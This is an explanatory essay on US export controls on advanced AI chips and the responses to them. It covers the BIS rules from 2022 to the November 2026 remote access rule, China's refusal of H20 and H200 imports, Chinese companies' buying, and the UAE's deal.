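# How states respond to export controls on advanced AI hardware

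## What the chip controls restrict, and how their terms have changed

An export control requires a government licence for the sale or transfer of certain goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to AI chips (processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models) and to the machines that make them. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

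As of early December 2026, selling an advanced AI chip to a buyer in China requires a licence from BIS. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for the best chips, and decides case by case for chips up to the level of the H200, a model from the American designer Nvidia. Sales to Chinese companies abroad, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, also require a licence. Since 19 November 2026, so do sales of chips that go into a data centre, in any country, that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Most of these terms also apply to Macau and to every country under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

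### What an AI chip consists of, and who makes the parts

A data-centre AI chip combines several components in one package. The logic die, a piece of silicon a few centimetres across with tens of billions of transistors, does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters and feed them to the die. With slower memory, the die would be idle much of the time. Packaging connects the die and the memory on a shared base, with wiring dense enough to carry the data between them.

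Different companies do each of these jobs. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes the two kinds of manufacturer that US rules name. "Front-end fabricators" create the circuits on a silicon wafer by photolithography, etching and deposition, and outsourced assembly and test companies package and test the result. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China but fabricates none of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading logic dies and does much of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all HBM. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate much of the market for other chipmaking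 equipment. Most chip designers use software from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys.

This concentration lets the United States restrict chips made elsewhere, because almost all chipmaking uses American tools or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, a lawyers' note, explains the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad, even those with no American content, if they are the direct product of American software, technology or essential plant equipment. A chip that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan for a customer in Singapore can therefore need a licence from Washington.

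In a June 2026 settlement, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, without the necessary licence (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). None of the goods were AI chips, but the rule that required the licence also covers AI chips.

The controls depend on allied governments' consent as well as American law. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence.

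### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required licences for advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain manufacturing equipment going to China. It also restricted what Americans could do to support advanced chipmaking there. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In its public briefing that month, BIS (2022) described the measures more modestly, as narrow in scope and intended to affect commerce as little as possible.

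A rule of this kind needs a way to decide which chips count as advanced. BIS's measure is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The multiplication makes chips comparable across number formats, since a processor generally runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

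1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits it is half as fast, and the product is the same.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower links and nearly all of the originals' calculating speed.

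BIS closed that route in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new rule replaced the link-speed test with one of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match the power of a few large ones. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the thresholds as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92. The H100 exceeds both several times over.

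The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to some 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, though BIS would presume approval for those outside the embargoed group. It introduced a headquarters test, under which a company counts as Chinese wherever it operates if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But its memory, which TPP does not measure, is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can answer users. The H20 was therefore weak for training but rather good for running models.

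In December 2024 BIS targeted the parts and tools China might use to make its own chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, controlled HBM sold as a separate component. A companion rule added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, BIS's register of parties that face extra licence requirements. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules aimed both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair the development of its own chip industry.

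In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last large measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few limits. Most other countries were in the second tier and had national ceilings, generally 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Embargoed countries formed the third tier and still could not buy them. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most capable closed AI models.

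The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS argued that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US rules, because American technology might have been used to make them. It added that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible military use. This second warning anticipated the 2026 rental rule but did not yet impose a general licence requirement.

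The cancellation left some confusion about whether the licence requirement for the 40-odd countries in the 2023 rule still applied. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) treats it as having applied until November 2026, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule as restoring it. Guidance from May 2026 supports Morrison Foerster's reading, at least on enforcement. In it, BIS (2026) said that its non-enforcement policy covered destination-based requirements, except where the chips were for companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or an embargoed country, so the requirements had not lapsed for Chinese companies.

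### The H20 and H200 licences

Between the AI Diffusion Rule and the rental rule, Washington reopened part of the Chinese market, on terms that news reports often run together.

The H20 came first. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, which stopped its sale to China. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, the companies' least capable data-centre products.

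The H200 followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. It has more and faster memory than the H100 and calculates as fast, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The 25% payment to the United States that Trump announced is in practice a tariff, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) notes, although his description made it sound like the earlier deal at a higher rate. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the duty is due when they enter the United States for testing before going on to China. A tariff is also easier to reconcile with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports.

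The remaining conditions are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

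- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sample if it chooses;
- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

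The volume cap on sales to China is tighter than it looks because it is tied to American purchases of the same model, so it stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes it should refuse the licence. The rule therefore favours chips in China over chips in third countries, even though American officials might find it easier to inspect chips there. However, the Chinese government steered its companies away from both the H20 and the H200.

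### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they could not buy. The controls covered shipments of hardware, and a customer who sends work over the internet to a data centre in Johor or Jakarta receives none. BIS had earlier advised that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside the export regulations, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law.

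BIS then acted without it. On 16 November 2026 it released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. In H100s the limit is:

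12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Press reports round this to 750. About 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, each with a TPP of roughly 36,000, reach the threshold. Leading developers train their models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the rule applies to customers far below that scale. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for low-volume orders would have let companies ship more than twice as much without a licence.

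Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. Splitting the work between sites does not help, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that operate as one pool. Using an intermediary does not help either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the count includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The rule also applies after delivery, and the National Law Review (2026) notes that if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use itself needs authorisation. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping.

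The controls exempt one use. Exporters need no licence for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, the software that ranks products or videos for users of a shop or social network, if they file a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Data centres that American companies operate abroad are not exempt from the rental control.

Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from, so it is unclear how firm the deadline is.

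The rule also now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be illegally diverted to unlicensed buyers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS says it may respond with import restrictions or lower the country's status in the US control system.

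In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a favoured country group and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centres. Holland & Knight report that under the November rule chips for the UAE need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on the approved list. An approved Emirati company can therefore buy chips more freely than a Singaporean one, although the AI Diffusion Rule had put both countries in its second tier.

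The rule also tightens the terms for chip factories. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer is from China, another country that faces licence requirements or one of the five newly added countries. This affects states that hope to avoid the controls by designing their own chips and ordering them from TSMC.

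The rule may not stand in full. BIS had pressed Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text.

A state facing these terms can refuse them and build its own chips, buy what the United States offers, or retaliate and bargain for better terms.

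## The case for refusing the terms and building at home

China is the main example of a state that refuses such terms. The United States offered it Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and both times the Chinese government kept most of the chips out, although Chinese companies wanted to buy them. This thinking predates the chip controls. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* quotes a 2006 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote that in vital areas "real core technologies cannot be bought".

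### The ZTE and Huawei cut-offs

In 2006 that was largely a prediction. Two American decisions later gave Chinese leaders cases to point to.

The first concerned ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and it stopped its main operations within about a month. It survived because President Trump stepped in after a request from China's president, Xi Jinping. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS, which lifted the ban in July.

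Xi had wanted Chinese control of core technologies well before the ZTE ban made the matter urgent. Chinascope cites speeches from 2013 in which he called for effort in areas "where our necks can be choked". New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) reports that he toured high-tech facilities in the spring of the ban and called for self-reliance. In a speech that May, published in English as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science and High Ground for Innovation* (2021), he listed high-end chips among China's bottlenecks and said experience had repeatedly shown that core technologies might not be for sale when the country needed them. He also called for more international cooperation, and did not propose to cut China off from foreign science.

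BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from most American suppliers, but Huawei had stockpiled parts and TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in May and August 2020 to block this production, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

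Huawei's experience showed that Chinese companies could not secure their supply of advanced chips by replacing American parts with Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese ones, as they might have concluded after ZTE. Nearly every foreign factory uses American tools, so only a supply chain inside China would be out of Washington's reach.

Xi Jinping's *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (2020), a speech to a party commission that April, set out what China's supply chains should do. Every important product should have at least one alternative source, and sectors that bear on national security should be able to run on domestic supplies in an emergency. Xi also wanted foreign industry to depend more on China, to deter other countries from cutting off supplies. The immediate prompt was the pandemic, which had disrupted supply chains everywhere,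 so the restrictions on Huawei were not the only influence. But the party's theory journal did not publish the speech until the end of October, about six weeks after TSMC's last deliveries to Huawei. TechCentral's *China's Xi wants to diversify supply chains amid US curbs* (2020) notes that the journal did not explain the delay.

### Beijing's reasons for refusing

The Chinese government has said little in public about why it blocks chips that Washington is willing to sell. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, neither the industry ministry nor the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, answered questions about the H200. The government's reasons have to be inferred from speeches, plans, protests against American policy and press reports that cite unnamed officials.

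The reason officials give most openly for building at home is that a foreign supplier can withdraw the chips at will. On 25 April 2025, shortly after Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China must master high-end chips and build AI hardware and software under its own control. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official summary. The newsletter Sinocism interpreted the session at the time as more bad news for Nvidia.

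The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, makes this national policy. Its opening chapter warns of growing threats from "hegemony and power politics", the government's usual terms for American conduct (translated in EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology and for decisive breakthroughs in chips. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, found no definition of those measures in the plan, but points to an article in the Central Party School's journal that gives the American and European chip subsidy laws as examples of unconventional means. It also notes that none of the documents published with the plan explicitly orders a sweeping replacement of foreign products. Xi called for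 "high-level self-reliance" again in July (Gokce 2026, *China's Xi seeks 'high-level self-reliance' in science, technology*), and in August People's Daily's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026) repeated his description of self-reliance as the "key" to China's development.

The history of the H20 and H200 supports the worry about withdrawal. Within a year, Washington stopped sales of one chip, allowed them again and then approved a much better one, under a rule that BIS can rewrite at any time. But this is a stronger argument against relying on future deliveries than against taking a delivery now. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after the supplier stops selling, which is why Huawei stockpiled.

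Chinese regulators have also raised the possibility that someone abroad could disable imported chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking, and American experts who said that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Members of Congress had in fact introduced bills to require tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had any. But a buyer can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function, so the suspicion is difficult to dispel. It would justify keeping American chips out of ministries and power grids, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from a company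 that trains a shopping assistant.

For commercial buyers, the effect on Chinese chipmakers probably matters more. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers need revenue to pay for their next products, and they need programmers to adapt software to their chips, since most AI software is written for Nvidia's. Each large H200 order postpones that work. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, says officials reviewed the terms for H200 imports to avoid undermining the domestic industry and regard American chips as a stopgap until that industry catches up.

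American supporters of the sales make the same assumption. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington appear to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If they are right, a Chinese government that wants its own chip industry has good reason to decline the sales.

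The last reason is political. Beijing regards the terms as humiliating and expects accepting them to invite more demands. Its fullest statement of this view is a video about tariffs, *Never Kneel Down*, which the Foreign Ministry released on 29 April 2025. American duties on Chinese goods then stood at 145%, while other countries had a 90-day pause to negotiate. According to the narration, given in Mediaite's *China Responds to Trump Tariffs With Defiant Propaganda Clip*, bowing to a bully is "like drinking poison to quench thirst", and standing firm keeps cooperation possible. The narrator offers three warnings: Toshiba, which the United States supposedly crushed after accusing Japan of dumping chips; the Plaza Accord, the 1985 currency agreement that the ministry blames for Japan's long stagnation; and Alstom, a French industrial group that the United States supposedly broke up by applying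 its laws abroad.

The two company stories are less clear than the ministry suggests. Alstom pleaded guilty in 2014 to bribing officials in several countries and agreed to pay $772 million. It was selling its power business to the American company General Electric at the time, and many in France believe the prosecution forced the sale, though Alstom's management denied this. Toshiba did suffer from American pressure in the 1980s, including sanctions after a subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. But it remained a major chipmaker for another three decades, and it collapsed after an accounting scandal and huge losses on nuclear power stations.

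Chinese officials have since described the chip controls in similar language. In May 2025, when BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the Commerce Ministry called this "unilateral bullying" and added that anyone who helped enforce such measures might be breaking Chinese law, Business Recorder reported. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi argued against any "one country" controlling AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the remote access rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the state-run Global Times reported. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation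 over new AI chip restrictions*.

Beijing thus protests against the controls while declining much of what they allow. These positions are consistent if it wants to escape American licensing decisions altogether, but outsiders cannot tell from the protests whether it would accept better terms. On 23 November a reporter asked Guo whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that Trump had said he wanted to sell. Guo replied only that China had already made its position on the controls clear, according to Global Times.

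### The H20, summer and autumn 2025

In mid-July 2025, when Washington agreed to license the H20 again, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that the remarks contributed to their decision to discourage purchases.

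The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia two weeks after the interview. Regulators then called in Tencent, ByteDance and other large companies, questioned their H20 purchases and raised concerns about information security, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. By late August Nvidia had told the H20's packaging and memory suppliers to suspend work. In September officials told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, and China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking anti-monopoly law. By early October customs officers had begun inspecting shipments. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

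Some reports offered another motive, that Beijing was using the refusal as leverage in trade talks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* mentions this, along with the Chinese government's claim that domestic processors now matched the H20. That claim was plausible for calculating speed, and Beijing gave up fairly little by refusing the H20, but refusing the far more powerful H200 was a bigger sacrifice.

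### The H200, 2026

When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Nvidia expected Chinese customers to want more than two million of the chips in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order over 200,000. That month, officials from the NDRC and the industry ministry met with both companies and Tencent to ask how many chips they needed and what they would use them for.

Chinese officials then changed their position almost weekly. In early January they told companies to pause purchases. On 8 January Bloomberg reported that approvals were likely within the quarter. By 13 January officials were telling companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories. Reuters's sources said customs officers had also been ordered to keep the chips out, but did not know whether the ban was temporary.

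By May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, but almost no chips had arrived. Beijing relaxed its position a little in July. According to CNA, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, a tenth of the expected demand, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running trained models (inference).

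The first real deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the rest off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many.

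By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, enough for six training clusters of 100,000 chips each. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The price of a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

Nvidia's accounts give another indication of how many chips it sold. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, the unofficial price had been about $300,000 for a server, or $37,500 per chip. At that price the sales would amount to:

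2,400,000,000 ÷ 37,500 = 64,000 chips

This is a rough figure, since Nvidia's own price may well have been lower and the number of chips higher. But it suggests that Chinese customers had paid for only a small part of the stock in Hong Kong.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China on 17 November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors about the halt and said the company expected no revenue from those products, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the decision with American scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese business, and reports that Nvidia's board had set up a panel to oversee national security and export compliance. If that scrutiny led to the decision, the supply stopped because of US politics, as Beijing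 had long said it might.

China has not refused every American chip. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing admits them, its policy will look less like a boycott of Nvidia than an attempt to ration the chips that compete most directly with Huawei's best.

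### How Beijing steers buyers to Chinese chips

Most of this steering is informal. Officials call companies in, ask about their plans and tell them what the government would prefer. The instructions are rarely published, so companies have no text to challenge and officials can change course within days. In January 2026 they told companies to buy H200s only when "necessary", without defining the word. The Decoder suggests they left it vague so they could loosen the policy if Chinese AI models fell too far behind.

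The NDRC must also formally approve every H200 purchase, which lets Beijing decide who gets the chips and what they do with them. It can allow a developer enough for training and leave inference, which can run on less capable chips, to Chinese suppliers.

Customs checks back up the instructions. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* describes how the Cyberspace Administration coordinated inspections at major ports in autumn 2025. Inspectors looked first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to meet US rules, and later for all advanced semiconductors. They also targeted smuggled chips, since a ban on legal imports would do little for Huawei if buyers turned to smugglers. The Financial Times had estimated that at least $1 billion worth of smuggled chips entered China in three months of 2025. Reuters' sources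 said in November 2026 that small quantities of H200s were still arriving through intermediaries despite the checks.

The state can be stricter about projects it funds. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that H200 approvals were near, but that the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies would remain barred.

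Officials also considered purchase quotas, which would require companies that buy H200s to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers' sales would then rise along with imports. There is no clear report that Beijing adopted a fixed ratio. It has a comparable rule for chipmakers, which must show that at least half the equipment in their new plants comes from Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report that The Decoder cites.

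### The cost to Chinese AI developers

A critic can accept all of Beijing's reasons and still object that Chinese AI developers need computing power now. CNA reports that the H200 has capabilities no Chinese chip yet matches, especially for training. Companies will pay three times last year's price for it, so they evidently cannot get what they need elsewhere. The Decoder argues from China's point of view that hardware independence helps little if the country falls far behind in software.

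The objection is strongest when Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand. Tom's Hardware noted in October 2025 that they were short of high-bandwidth memory and factory capacity. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, keeping out an H200 leaves China with one fewer chip and does not bring Huawei another sale that year. Blocking imports helps the home industry only if it changes what happens later, for instance by persuading investors that the market will still be there when new factories open, or by making programmers learn to use Chinese chips.

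Chinese commentators reply that AI progress depends on more than chips. Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, told Global Times in November 2026 that American controls raise the cost of training AI but cannot "cap China's growth", because algorithms and efficiency matter too. Chen offered no figures. The government seems to hold a similar view. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a leading model that needed unusually little computing power, and TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that this success strengthened the government's confidence that better software could make up for scarce chips. However, DeepSeek is an imperfect example, because it trained on Nvidia hardware and, according to reports cited by The Decoder, obtained some of it through smugglers.

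A more concrete answer is to use existing chips better. Local governments in China built data centres that stood partly idle, and Xi has warned officials against wasteful spending on AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that American controls are pushing Beijing towards policies that get more out of the hardware it has. One is a national network that pools computing power and sends work wherever there is spare capacity. This helps with inference and smaller jobs, but training a leading model is harder to spread around the country because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data over very fast links.

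Beijing's best reply may be that it never refused completely. It has let in some H200s for training, kept the power to admit more, and reserved as much of the inference market as it can for Chinese chips. Until November 2026 its companies could also rent advanced chips abroad, so blocking imports hurt them less than the number of chips in Hong Kong suggests. The remote access rule limits such rentals just as Nvidia has stopped shipping. If Beijing now decides that its developers need the H200, the chip may no longer be on offer.

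## The case for buying what is offered

Most Chinese companies that train large AI models want to buy American chips for as long as they can get them, while also developing Chinese ones. Their main argument is that waiting would put them behind competitors. A company that trains a better model this year wins customers whose fees help pay for the next one. If it waits three years for a Chinese chip as good as the H200, its rivals will have trained several generations of models by then. Companies that buy American chips can also keep funding domestic alternatives.

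### The Chinese buyers

Companies applied to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a US House committee released. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that BIS also rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. An application does not commit anyone to buy, so these figures probably overstate firm demand. ByteDance is privately owned and holds no public earnings calls, so outsiders mostly have to infer its view from what it tries to buy.

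Tencent has been more open. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November 2026 that the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tencent had just lost a large source of computing power. According to ServerNews' *Tencent*, reports in October said the company had rented 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, which dropped the deal in November.

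On the same call, Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said the rule would barely hurt the company's cloud revenue. The cloud business mainly runs trained models, and the newer ones need only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent therefore already divides the work much as Beijing wants, using Chinese chips for inference and American ones for training. Lau also expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. He and the government seem to disagree less about that goal than about how many American chips to use in the meantime.

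Alibaba has had to ration computing power. In November 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to meet demand. *Сословное право доступа*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that Alibaba gave priority to customers who used its full range of cloud services, while those who only rented chips for simple tasks had to wait. Wu added that even Alibaba's three- to five-year-old chips were running at full capacity. This supports the case for buying, since it suggests that a chip delivered today would still earn money years after a cut-off.

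A year later Wu acknowledged that the remote access rule would affect Alibaba's data-centre construction and make its 2027 products less certain. The columnist Francis Fong reports in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that the company is already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, and expects domestic chips to make up most of its new AI processors from next year. Alibaba is probably the clearest case of a company that buys chips while developing its own. But its progress can also support Beijing's position, because a company that can train a leading model on its own chips needs Nvidia's less.

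Smaller developers have no such fallback. Analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura expect independent AI labs, except perhaps DeepSeek, to find it harder than Alibaba or ByteDance to secure advanced chips for their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. Refusing the chips on offer therefore does the most harm to companies that did not stockpile chips and cannot design their own.

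### What the Gulf states gave and got

The UAE has gone furthest in accepting American terms. In 2024 G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its holdings in Chinese companies. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, that cleared the way for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft, whose president joined G42's board. Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) reports that the UAE also removed Chinese staff. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States as well.

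In return, Washington allowed G42 in November 2025 to buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, then its most advanced chips. Six months later Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to the United States, announced the first delivery of advanced chips and said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging" (Khaleej Times, *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official*, 2026).

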